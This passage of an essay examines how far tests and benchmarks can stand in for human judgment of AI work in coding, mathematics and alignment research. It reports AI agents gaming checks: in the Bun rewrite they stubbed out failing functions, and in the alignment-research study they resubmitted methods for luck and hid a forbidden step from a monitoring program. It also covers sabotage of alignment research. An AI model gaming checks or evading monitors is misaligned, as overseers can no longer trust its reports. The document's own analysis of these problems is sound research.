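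Software is a good place to try out these ideas because programmers can test many parts of a program automatically within seconds. *SWE-bench Verified* is a benchmark of 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source projects and later fixed. An AI system receives a problem's description and the project's code, then writes a fix. The benchmark checks this fix with tests that the system never sees. Some of them failed before the human fix and passed after it, and others check that nothing else has broken.

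Real projects also have maintainers, who read each proposed change and decide whether to accept it. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported how often maintainers would accept changes that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR didn't tell them who had written each change, and mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

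The maintainers approved only 68 percent of those human changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure. A model with 34 percent of its changes approved would score 50 percent. On this adjusted scale, the pass rate from automated tests was on average 24 points higher than the maintainers' approval rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for the noise in their decisions.

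The standard comes from only 47 changes, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 54 to 80 percent. The model in the example could therefore score anywhere from 43 to 63 percent. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. However, the maintainers' disagreements with the earlier decisions were often small, and on average they rated the human changes as 90 percent of the way to acceptable. When METR counted every change rated above 80 percent as a success, the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

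METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some changes didn't fix the problem, some fixed it but broke other code, and others worked but were poorly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 4 Opus had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. More tests could catch the first two types of failure, which concern what the program does, but nobody can write a complete test of whether colleagues will find code easy to work with.

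METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked with old versions of the code and without their usual automatic checks. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so current systems may do considerably better. The gap varied among projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, and METR found what it calls weak evidence that it was widening over time.

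METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an earlier study, gives more detail about what the tests missed. An AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes and found none good enough to accept as it stood, although four had passed all the tests. The table lists the problems in those four, with a rough judgment of how far a machine could detect each.

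| Problem | Found in | Could a machine detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The change doesn't do its main job correctly | 1 of 4 | Usually, with more tests |
| The agent wrote too few tests of its own | 4 of 4 | Partly, by measuring how much of the code the tests run |
| Documentation is missing or below standard | 3 of 4 | It can detect missing text, but not unclear text |
| Formatting breaks the project's rules | 3 of 4 | Yes |
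| The code is hard to read or maintain | 2 of 4 | Only in part |

Four changes are too few to support firm percentages. Still, several of these requirements can be checked, and the benchmark's tests didn't cover them. Adding those checks would mean that fewer changes pass the tests without satisfying a maintainer, and would leave the last problem in the table as the main one for people to judge.

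METR's staff estimated that a change that had passed the tests would still need an average of 26 minutes of human work to be acceptable. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours per task, so about a third of the work remained. METR warns that these estimates are very rough, partly because the people who made them weren't the projects' own developers.

### Correct work that fails the tests

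Tests can also be too strict. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 problems (59.4 percent).

Some of the tests were too narrow, accepting only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests were too wide, checking for things the description left out. One original fix had solved three problems, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one. Narrow tests accounted for 35.5 percent of the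 audited problems and wide ones for 18.8 percent. Three hired experts had already reviewed each problem to filter out such faults.

Unfair tests can reward a system for what it remembers from training. One task required a new parameter that its description didn't mention. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that such a parameter had appeared around that time. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks, which means the models had seen them in training. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. Among other things, it now recommends tasks that experts write privately, with trained reviewers judging each solution as a whole, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources.

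The audit also affects METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. If many of those changes were correct, the maintainers' true acceptance rate would be higher and the gap smaller. METR checked 31 failing changes to 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem. Correcting for that barely changed its results. This is compatible with the audit, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. Even so, METR's check was small and not a random sample, so the true gap could be somewhat smaller than 24 points.

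Both errors arose because somebody took a fix that people had accepted after reading it and tried to turn their reasons into tests. The tests left out some things the maintainers cared about and checked others, such as the name of a function, that they might not have minded.

### Programs with something to copy

AI systems have done far better where their work could be checked against an existing program. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rules out many of these mistakes.

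Bun's developers had already written a large set of tests in TypeScript. The tests checked what Bun did and didn't depend on the language it was written in, so they worked for both the old and new versions. On one Linux system they made almost 1.4 million separate checks. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, some writing code and others looking for faults in it. After 11 days every test passed on all six types of system that Bun supports, with none skipped or deleted. The work would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices, and Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year by hand.

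The million checks still missed 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In Zig, for example, the code inside one type of safety check always runs. In Rust, the compiler removes the similar-looking command, and all the code inside it, from the released version of a program. One of these checks contained a step that Bun needed, so a feature worked in the developers' test version but failed for some users. In another case, an agent left a temporary number in place, which cut the maximum number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

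*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. The agents had no existing program to translate. In two weeks and for just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The compiler passed 99 percent of most standard test suites.

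Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the agents' working environment. He writes that the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. At first the work divided easily because the test suites contained hundreds of independent tests, and each agent could pick a failing one. The Linux kernel was different because it either worked as a whole or didn't. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

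His solution was to compile a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC, an established compiler. If the kernel worked, the files from the new compiler were fine. If it failed, an agent could switch more files back to GCC until it found the one responsible. The agents could therefore test the new compiler on a few files at a time, much as the clicks let Simon's thief test one dial at a time, and they could work on different files at once. They still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, like the island and the fan.

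In both projects the engineer made a small number of decisions with large consequences, and kept making others while the agents worked.

| | Bun | The C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| What supplied the right answers | The behaviour of the old version, through its tests | Standard test suites and GCC |
| What the engineer decided at the start | To use Rust, to translate everything at once, and to stay close to the old code | To build a compiler from nothing, what it had to support, and parts of its internal design |
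| What he changed along the way | He banned commands with which agents undid each other's work, and told reviewers to reject elaborate excuses for workarounds | He added stricter tests when new features kept breaking old ones |
| What he judged at the end | Whether the tests had really run, and whether to adopt the new version | How good the code was, and where the agents had reached their limits |

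Some of the decisions corrected agents that had satisfied a test without doing the work. When Sumner told them to get every section of the program to compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones, so the sections compiled but those functions did nothing. He didn't need another test to see that this was wrong, because he knew why he had asked. He edited the instructions, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours.

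Staying close to the old code also solved most of the quality problem that METR's maintainers had raised. The Rust version kept the design that Bun's developers had worked out over five years, so anyone who understood the Zig version could follow it, and the team didn't have to judge a new design. The compiler had no earlier version to copy. Carlini considered its code reasonable but far from what an expert would write, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC with all optimisations turned off. He tried hard to remove several of its limitations, but new features often broke old ones, as Simon's argument would predict for a system with too many connections between its parts.

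Both accounts come from employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. The company has more reason to describe its successes than its failures. Some evidence comes from outside the company. The programmer Simon Willison found in July 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was running the Rust version of Bun on its users' computers. Willison (2026) also summarised Chris Lattner's review of the compiler. Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, was generally impressed. He thought that AI was taking over implementation, including rewriting and translation, and that this made design and looking after the software more important.

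An existing program can also stop being a good standard if people keep improving it. In a later post, Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, on several attempts to rewrite it in Rust. In the three weeks or so since those versions appeared, his team had made more than 200 fixes to the original, some of them for security holes, and none of the rewrites included these fixes. Tests that compare a rewrite with the curl of three weeks earlier would pass even if the rewrite still had all of those faults.

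## Can research be divided into checkable steps?

The programmers who translated Bun could compare every piece with a version that already worked. Researchers rarely have anything to compare with, because nobody knows the answer yet. They also make more kinds of decisions. Someone who studies falling bus ridership has to choose that question over others and define it clearly enough that people would recognise an answer, perhaps by asking whether longer waits make regular riders stop taking the bus. She proposes answers, checks them against data and interprets the result, for example by deciding whether a finding from one city applies to another.

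AI systems have made the most progress on producing and checking candidates. Benchmarks such as PaperBench mainly test this part, since a system that reproduces a published paper starts from a question someone else chose and framed. The case for dividing up research therefore depends on how much work it takes to choose and frame questions and interpret results, and on whether people can do that work separately from the rest.

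### Writing a score for AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's 2025 system AlphaEvolve shows how much a system can do once a person has framed the problem. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a collection of computer programs, each encoding a possible solution. A language model alters some of the better programs to make new ones, and an evaluator, which the user typically supplies, scores each new program. The best join the collection, and the cycle repeats.

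A user of AlphaEvolve has to write down what she wants before the search starts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, lists a plain-language description of the problem and a starting program, usually a naive solution, as inputs. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a paper on software for computing on encrypted data, a programmer supplies instructions, some starting code and the evaluator.

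The evaluator may be short but hard to get right. Take Wei's example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones, each with sides of length 1. The obvious score is the side length of the outer hexagon. If the evaluator doesn't check for overlaps, the best answer is to stack all eleven in the same place, which gives a side of 1. A person would notice this error, because the outer hexagon needs at least eleven times the area of a small one, so its side must be at least √11, or about 3.32. But they might not notice if the evaluator ignores very small overlaps, which would let the search find a side slightly shorter than is possible.

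An evaluator that rejects every overlap gives nearly all the early attempts the same failing score, so the search can't favor the ones that are close to working. A penalty that grows with the overlap would help, but if the penalty is too small, an overlapping arrangement will get the best score.

People often discover such problems only after they see the first results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that subject experts spent considerable effort over many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Framing the problem therefore took repeated exchanges with the system. The finished evaluator, like the Houston board's percentage, contains little of what people learned in the process.

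Most research questions don't have a score of this kind. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the great majority of open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, not for an object that a program can test. Even problems that ask for such an object can be hard to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has a benchmark of 50 open problems with a custom checking program for each. In July 2026 it removed two problems because their programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. Epoch also estimates that between 10 and 40 percent of its problems have no solution of the required form, and a program that only tests proposed solutions can't show that none exists.

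### What Erdős meant

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems in papers spanning decades. Thomas Bloom, the second author of *FrontierMath Erdős*, collects them on a website, which in September 2026 listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. Because many are short and easy to state, they have become a popular test for AI systems. They also show that a lot can depend on exactly how a problem is stated.

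Problem 728 is about how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *a*, *b* and *n* are whole numbers and *n*! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The published wording required *a* and *b* to be larger than some fraction of *n*, and the gap to be larger than some multiple of the logarithm of *n*. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, the wording left out an upper limit on the gap, which made the literal statement trivial. For example, if *n* and *b* are both 10 and *a* is 1,000, both products are 10! × 1,000!, so the first divides the second, and the gap is 1,000. Increasing *a* makes the gap as large as you like.

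The repaired version requires the gap to lie between two multiples of the logarithm of *n*. The trick then fails for large *n*, because *a* would have to equal the gap and also exceed a fixed fraction of *n*, but the gap is tiny compared with *n*.

Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes AI systems' work on this problem. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Harmonic's Aristotle system had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the vague problem statement, but nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that reading. After discussing the wording, people on the website's forum agreed to treat the proof as a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had identified as the real problem. Aristotle produced a formal proof of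 that version on 6 January.

Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously. Lean accepted both proofs, so people had to recognize that the first had missed the point, using their knowledge of which versions of the problem were trivial and which were interesting. Once they had settled the statement, the machines needed about a day. The statement remains an interpretation, and *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) describes the result as answering a strengthened version of an ambiguous question.

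There are other cases like Problem 728. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a trial in which a proof-searching agent attempted all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems then available and resolved nine. These came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. One of the others asked about the "density" of a set without specifying which definition. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version is still open.

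Errors of this kind are probably more common among solved problems than among all problems, because a wrongly written statement tends to be easier to settle. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, makes this point about its own problems. If 5 of 100 statements are wrongly written, and a system settles half of those but only 2 percent of the correct ones, it settles on average 2.5 wrongly written statements and 1.9 correct ones. More than half of its successes then fail to settle the intended conjecture. The actual rate may be much lower. People reviewed all 44 conjectures from the same source that an earlier system had resolved, and found no wrongly written statements.

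Framing a problem also includes checking whether somebody has already solved it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, tested 700 conjectures that Bloom's website labelled "open". According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), they addressed 13 of them, five with apparently new solutions and eight by finding existing solutions in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) mentions another problem, number 397, which had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

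AI systems can help with this work as well as with proofs. The eight existing solutions are one example, and *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the model corrected a misprint in the statement of problem 1041. A paper or a misprint is easy to confirm once found, but it is harder to confirm which of two well-formed questions Erdős cared about, because the evidence is a few lines of text and mathematicians' sense of what is interesting.

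### Sixty-eight hard questions

Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark keeps these human decisions separate from the rest of the work. In August 2026 Bloom selected 68 open conjectures whose solutions, if a person had produced them, would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He calls the selection a "very personal and subjective judgement". If a problem was ambiguous, he chose the version that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* already had Lean statements for 50 of the conjectures. Epoch had an AI system write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

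After that, people no longer had to judge the answers. Each model had one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions.

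Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people or machines as of 29 October. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts. Two months earlier, Bloom had estimated that AI systems had ever solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

The benchmark probably underestimates the models, because writing a proof that a computer can check may take much more work than finding the proof. When an OpenAI model solved a famous Erdős problem about distances between points, its argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

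Even when a proof has been fully checked, people still have to interpret the result. Erdős's first problem, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. One such set is 1, 2, 4 and 8. Another is 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number in a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra proved that no fraction works for all sets. The proof doesn't show how many numbers a set needs before its largest number can fall below a given fraction of 2^*n*, though Adamczewski and Bloom think more work could supply this. Mathematicians also don't know how small the largest number can be, and have proved only that it can't be much smaller than 2^*n* divided by the square root of *n*.

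Bloom found the argument more natural after he restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He and Adamczewski describe their summaries of the five solutions as placeholders until experts write proper papers.

Adamczewski and Bloom also stress that the benchmark measures how well a system solves problems, not how well it finds them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what his crucial lemmas should state than to prove them. A lemma is an intermediate result used to prove a larger one. So in Litt's work, the hard part is often dividing the problem into steps.

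### Research with a score

Studies of AI research show how much difference a score prepared in advance makes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten types of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each type, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents could see each other's scores and build on each other's code.

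Success was checkable because other researchers had already written tests for these behaviours. Chen and colleagues used three to five of these tests for each behaviour and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score each method closed. If a perfect score is 1, the untrained model scores 0.4 and the trained one 0.7, the method has closed half the gap.

They combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three tests, its score is the cube root of their product, 0.4, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.57. A method that makes no progress on any one test scores zero overall. This avoids the problem with the medical rubric, where nine minor strengths could outweigh leaving out the ambulance. The evaluator also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following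 instructions.

The agents improved their scores on all ten behaviours. The best method for each also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every case. But when agents worked towards a single test, their methods didn't carry over to other tests, so the results depended on people choosing several different tests of the same behaviour.

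Some agents tried to raise their scores by cheating. Some resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others trained on imitations of the tests or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4 percent in which they detected cheating, but any cheating they missed would still be in the results.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. Each had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could see how each method scored and try again, while the researchers submitted their ideas untested. The agents also tried about 150 methods per behaviour, compared with about four from people. Even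 if the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best of 150 scores would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only about one.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat this as evidence for a division of labour, not as a direct contest. In that division, people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. In a further experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. In this sort of research, people seem to contribute more by deciding what to measure than by suggesting how to improve it.

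### Research without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, two research questions without a score. Both came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was whether developers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's internal numbers. The second was how to build an alarm that warns, without access to the right answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question.

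The two studies divided the work very differently.

| Part of the research | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People picked ten known types of bad behaviour | The papers' authors supplied the question |
| Framing it | People chose the tests and how to combine them | The agent decided what evidence would answer it |
| Producing candidates | Agents proposed and ran about 150 methods per behaviour | The agent proposed and ran experiments |
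| Checking them | A program scored every attempt | AI reviewers commented on drafts, then the papers' authors graded the result |
| Interpreting the result | People tested whether the methods carried over to other situations | The agent drew its own conclusions |

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, give the agents an extra day, and ask them to make their papers more readable. But the original authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

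They objected mainly to the agents' judgment. The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that the requested kind of alarm was impossible. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent had tested only a few signals, and their failure could not show that every possible signal would fail.

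The agents could ask AI reviewers to assess their drafts, but the feedback didn't fix the papers. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It raised many of the problems that the authors later identified as most serious, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, although they had time to start again and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Each criticism could be checked, but deciding that one of them undermined the project required judging the project as a whole.

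Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated the question about the alarm with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw most of the same failures, although that agent found more realistic data. They haven't tested newer models, such as Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic limits what Claude Fable 5 can do in advanced AI research.

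Expert grades are unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. So a score just below the bar would have meant little, but both graders were confident that these papers were far below it.

### Handing over alignment research

These results bear on whether people could safely have AI systems work out how to align more advanced ones. Wentworth expects people who delegate this work to miss its defects, as he thinks buyers do with refrigerators. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, has argued instead that evaluating research is generally easier than producing it.

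The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that whether research can be divided into checkable steps depends on the type of research. People can most easily judge work that raises a measurable score. They are reasonably good at judging ordinary experiments, because they can repeat the experiments and test the predictions. They have the most trouble with conceptual work, such as an argument that a safety method will keep working on AI systems far more capable than any that exist.

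Chen and colleagues' study belongs to the easiest of these categories. Kirgis and colleagues' experiments are closer to ordinary science, and they partly support Leike. The authors needed months to answer their questions but could recognise a bad answer after a much shorter review. However, they were unusually good judges because they had already done the research, and nobody has done that for the unsolved parts of alignment. The agents' mistakes were also fairly obvious. A stronger system might make fewer but subtler mistakes, and the experiments don't show whether the same reviewers would catch them.

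Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about such mistakes. They distinguish three ways a programme of automated alignment research could fail. The AI system could sabotage the work. People and AI systems together could fail to find a solution, though people would at least know that they had failed. Or the research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, so that developers confidently build an unsafe system. This third failure could happen even if the AI systems doing the research were honest.

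Chen and colleagues accept this warning for research that is hard to supervise. They argue that their own case is comparatively safe because they use tests chosen in advance, rather than open-ended judgment, to decide whether a method works. This is a good reply for the ten behaviours they studied, but choosing the tests still requires judgment. A developer has to decide whether less deception in a small model under test is any evidence about a powerful model that could recognise the test. This is a conceptual question that she can't answer by getting a higher score.

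AI reviewers could help if they were reliable, and Kirgis and colleagues note that developers could then use them to train better AI researchers. But both papers in their study were poor, so the study can't show whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. Researchers who had another way to tell strong papers from weak ones could test this by giving the reviewers both.

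Another proposal is to test the judges without knowing the right answer. Developers would train AI systems to build the most convincing arguments they can for contradictory conclusions. If the judges, whether people or programs, gave high marks to both sides, developers would know not to trust that way of judging on that kind of question. They could then restrict arguments to steps that people judge reliably and try again. This would expose judges who can be persuaded of either conclusion, but not judges who consistently favour the same wrong one. For example, if everyone in a field shared a mistaken assumption, judges might give low marks to the argument for the correct conclusion.

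## How small is the part left to people?

Suppose a project takes one person 100 hours, and AI systems can do 90 of those hours of work without using any of her time. She still has 10 hours of work, so the project goes ten times faster, and making the systems better at their 90 hours can't speed it up further. But she will probably have to check what they produce. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, she spends 18 hours checking and 28 hours in total, so the project goes only about 3.6 times faster.

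The speed-up from handing off part of a task follows Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. If people keep a share *h* of the work, and checking the rest takes a fraction *c* of the time needed to do it, the speed-up is 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*c*). The table gives some results.

| Share of the work people keep | Checking is free | Checking takes a tenth as long as doing | Checking takes a fifth as long as doing |
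|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 times faster | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 5 percent | 20 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 1 percent | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 |

If checking work takes a fifth as long as doing it, cutting the share people do themselves from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the speed-up only from 3.6 times to 4.8 times. Halving the checking time would raise it to 5.3 times, even if people still did 10 percent of the work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, and the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

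### When quality multiplies

Amdahl's law covers the time a job takes, not the quality of the result. The economist Michael Kremer modelled quality in a 1993 paper, "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development", named after the type of rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, according to The Scaffold's newsletter article *the work that remains*, output is the product of the components' qualities, not their sum. If nine parts of a job have a quality of 1 and the tenth has a quality of 0.2, the average is 0.92 but the product is 0.2.

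The hours a task takes don't appear in this product. If someone spends two hours framing a 100-hour project and the framing has a quality of 0.5, the other 98 hours can't raise the result above 0.5. A human remainder that takes few hours can therefore limit the value of the whole project.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, she can spend more time on the rest. For example, suppose she has eight hours for four tasks, and a task that gets *t* hours of her time has a quality of 1 − 0.4/*t*. If she spends two hours on each, every task has a quality of 0.80 and the product of the four qualities is 0.41. If a machine does three of the tasks with a quality of 0.78, she can spend all eight hours on the fourth and raise its quality to 0.95. The product then rises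 to 0.45, although a task-by-task comparison would have favored her over the machine on all three.

Her own task also becomes more valuable as the machine improves. Raising its quality by 0.01 adds less than 0.005 to the product when the machine is at 0.78, but would add the full 0.01 if the machine were perfect. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation for this reason. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together for automation to be profitable, even when the machines improve smoothly.

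How well the model fits depends on the job. aleximas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives two examples where it fits: a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. But plenty of parts don't multiply. A bus network with ugly seats still takes people to work, and readers can skip a weak paragraph in a long report. Framing does seem to multiply, because everything built afterwards depends on it. The same is true of the final decision to accept a piece of work if nobody will look at it again.

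### Twice as many changes to review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer doubled in ten months, and by the end of the study the company labelled about 90 percent of changes as written by AI. The table shows what happened to reviewing.

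| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

AI can't account for the whole doubling. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5 times, with larger gains for those who had used it longer. Reviewers came under pressure because the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

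The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment. The company produced 3.1 times as many changes as before, and people commented on 21 percent of them. The number of changes with comments therefore rose by roughly two thirds, but they made up a much smaller share of the total.

Human review still delayed the changes that people examined. Before the target, 90 percent of changes with a substantive human review were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell because more changes skipped substantive human review, partly through AI review and automatic approval.

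Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were not disproportionately busy with repairs after submitting AI-written code. One reading is that much of the earlier reviewing was unnecessary. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is becoming hard to maintain. METR's maintainers found these faults, among others, in changes that had passed every test. The company was also unusually keen on AI and gave its developers unlimited use of the tools.

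The pattern extends beyond one company. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers code from 224 organisations working on AI, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time on all types of change, whether or not AI had visibly written the code. Longer changes could explain some of this fall, since a reviewer may have one objection to a change whether it has 50 lines or 500.

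### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far the gains from AI tools extend beyond writing code. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next.

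Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of related changes) and submitted about 150 percent more pull requests. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases (packaged versions that people can install).

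Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that each stage also needs human effort, which more code cannot easily replace. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. At 1, each doubling of one input would keep adding the same percentage to output, while at zero, extra code would add nothing without extra human effort. If code and human effort count equally at some stage, an elasticity of 0.25 means that doubling the code while people do the same amount of work raises output by about 21 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only about 26 percent.

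A count of releases may understate the benefit, because each release could contain more improvements than before. To see whether people were using the software more, Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise, and a growing share of them failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, but the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

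### Inside the AI companies

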